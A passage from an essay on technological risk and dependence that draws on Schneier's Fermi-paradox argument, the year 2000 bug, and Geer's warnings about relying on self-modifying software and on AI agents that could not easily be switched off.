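Bruce Schneier expects AI to make software safer in the long run, but he is much gloomier about technology in general. In *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox* (2022), he argues that attack methods develop faster than defences almost everywhere. Societies have usually survived reacting late because an attack did limited damage. Reacting late becomes fatal once a small group can destroy the human species, and Schneier thinks that if such a group can, "sooner or later they will". He suggests this might explain why we have seen no sign of alien civilisations. His examples of the danger are biotechnology, nanotechnology, climate change and "maybe someday cyberattack".

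If 1,000 groups had the power to destroy humanity, and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of using it in a given year, the risk would be about 1% a year and 63% over a century. But these numbers wouldn't stay fixed, because people would try to take that power away from the groups or build defences against it.

One of Schneier's readers objected that many people do work on problems ahead of time but get no attention when they succeed. The reader's example was the year 2000 bug, a flaw in programs that stored only the last two digits of the year. Programmers fixed a great many of these programs before the deadline. The example refutes the idea that people never act early, but the year 2000 bug was unusually easy to anticipate. Programmers knew when the failure would happen and how to fix the flaw, so the bug met both of Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation, and AI so far meets neither.

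A long quiet period can also make the eventual disaster worse. In the 2018 essay *A Rubicon*, Geer describes how accidents become rarer as engineers deal with known risks. People then conclude that they are safe and depend more on the technology, so the next failure affects more of their lives. Geer's example is the potato in Ireland, which was so successful that the population doubled in 60 years. By the time the famine began, most of the Irish lived on potatoes and milk alone. Counting famines during those 60 years would not have revealed the growing danger.

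Dependence is also hard to reverse. Geer notes that keeping paper records, cash and hand-operated switches is cheap because society has already paid for them. Rebuilding them, he says, would cost more than any country could raise. He wants people to keep using these alternatives regularly so that they still work in an emergency. A second copy of the same computer system can't replace them, because it protects against random faults but has the same flaws that an attacker could exploit in the first.

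Geer applies the same reasoning to software that modifies itself through machine learning. He thinks people should be able to find out why such a program made a decision before they depend on it, because it would be hard, perhaps impossible, to stop depending on it later. He is also wary of instant repairs, because they would take people out of the process entirely.

Healey's bank spent a week offline after Slammer, which few banks could do now. Similarly, a company that has handed most of its work to AI agents might be unable to switch them off for a week while someone looks for the fault.
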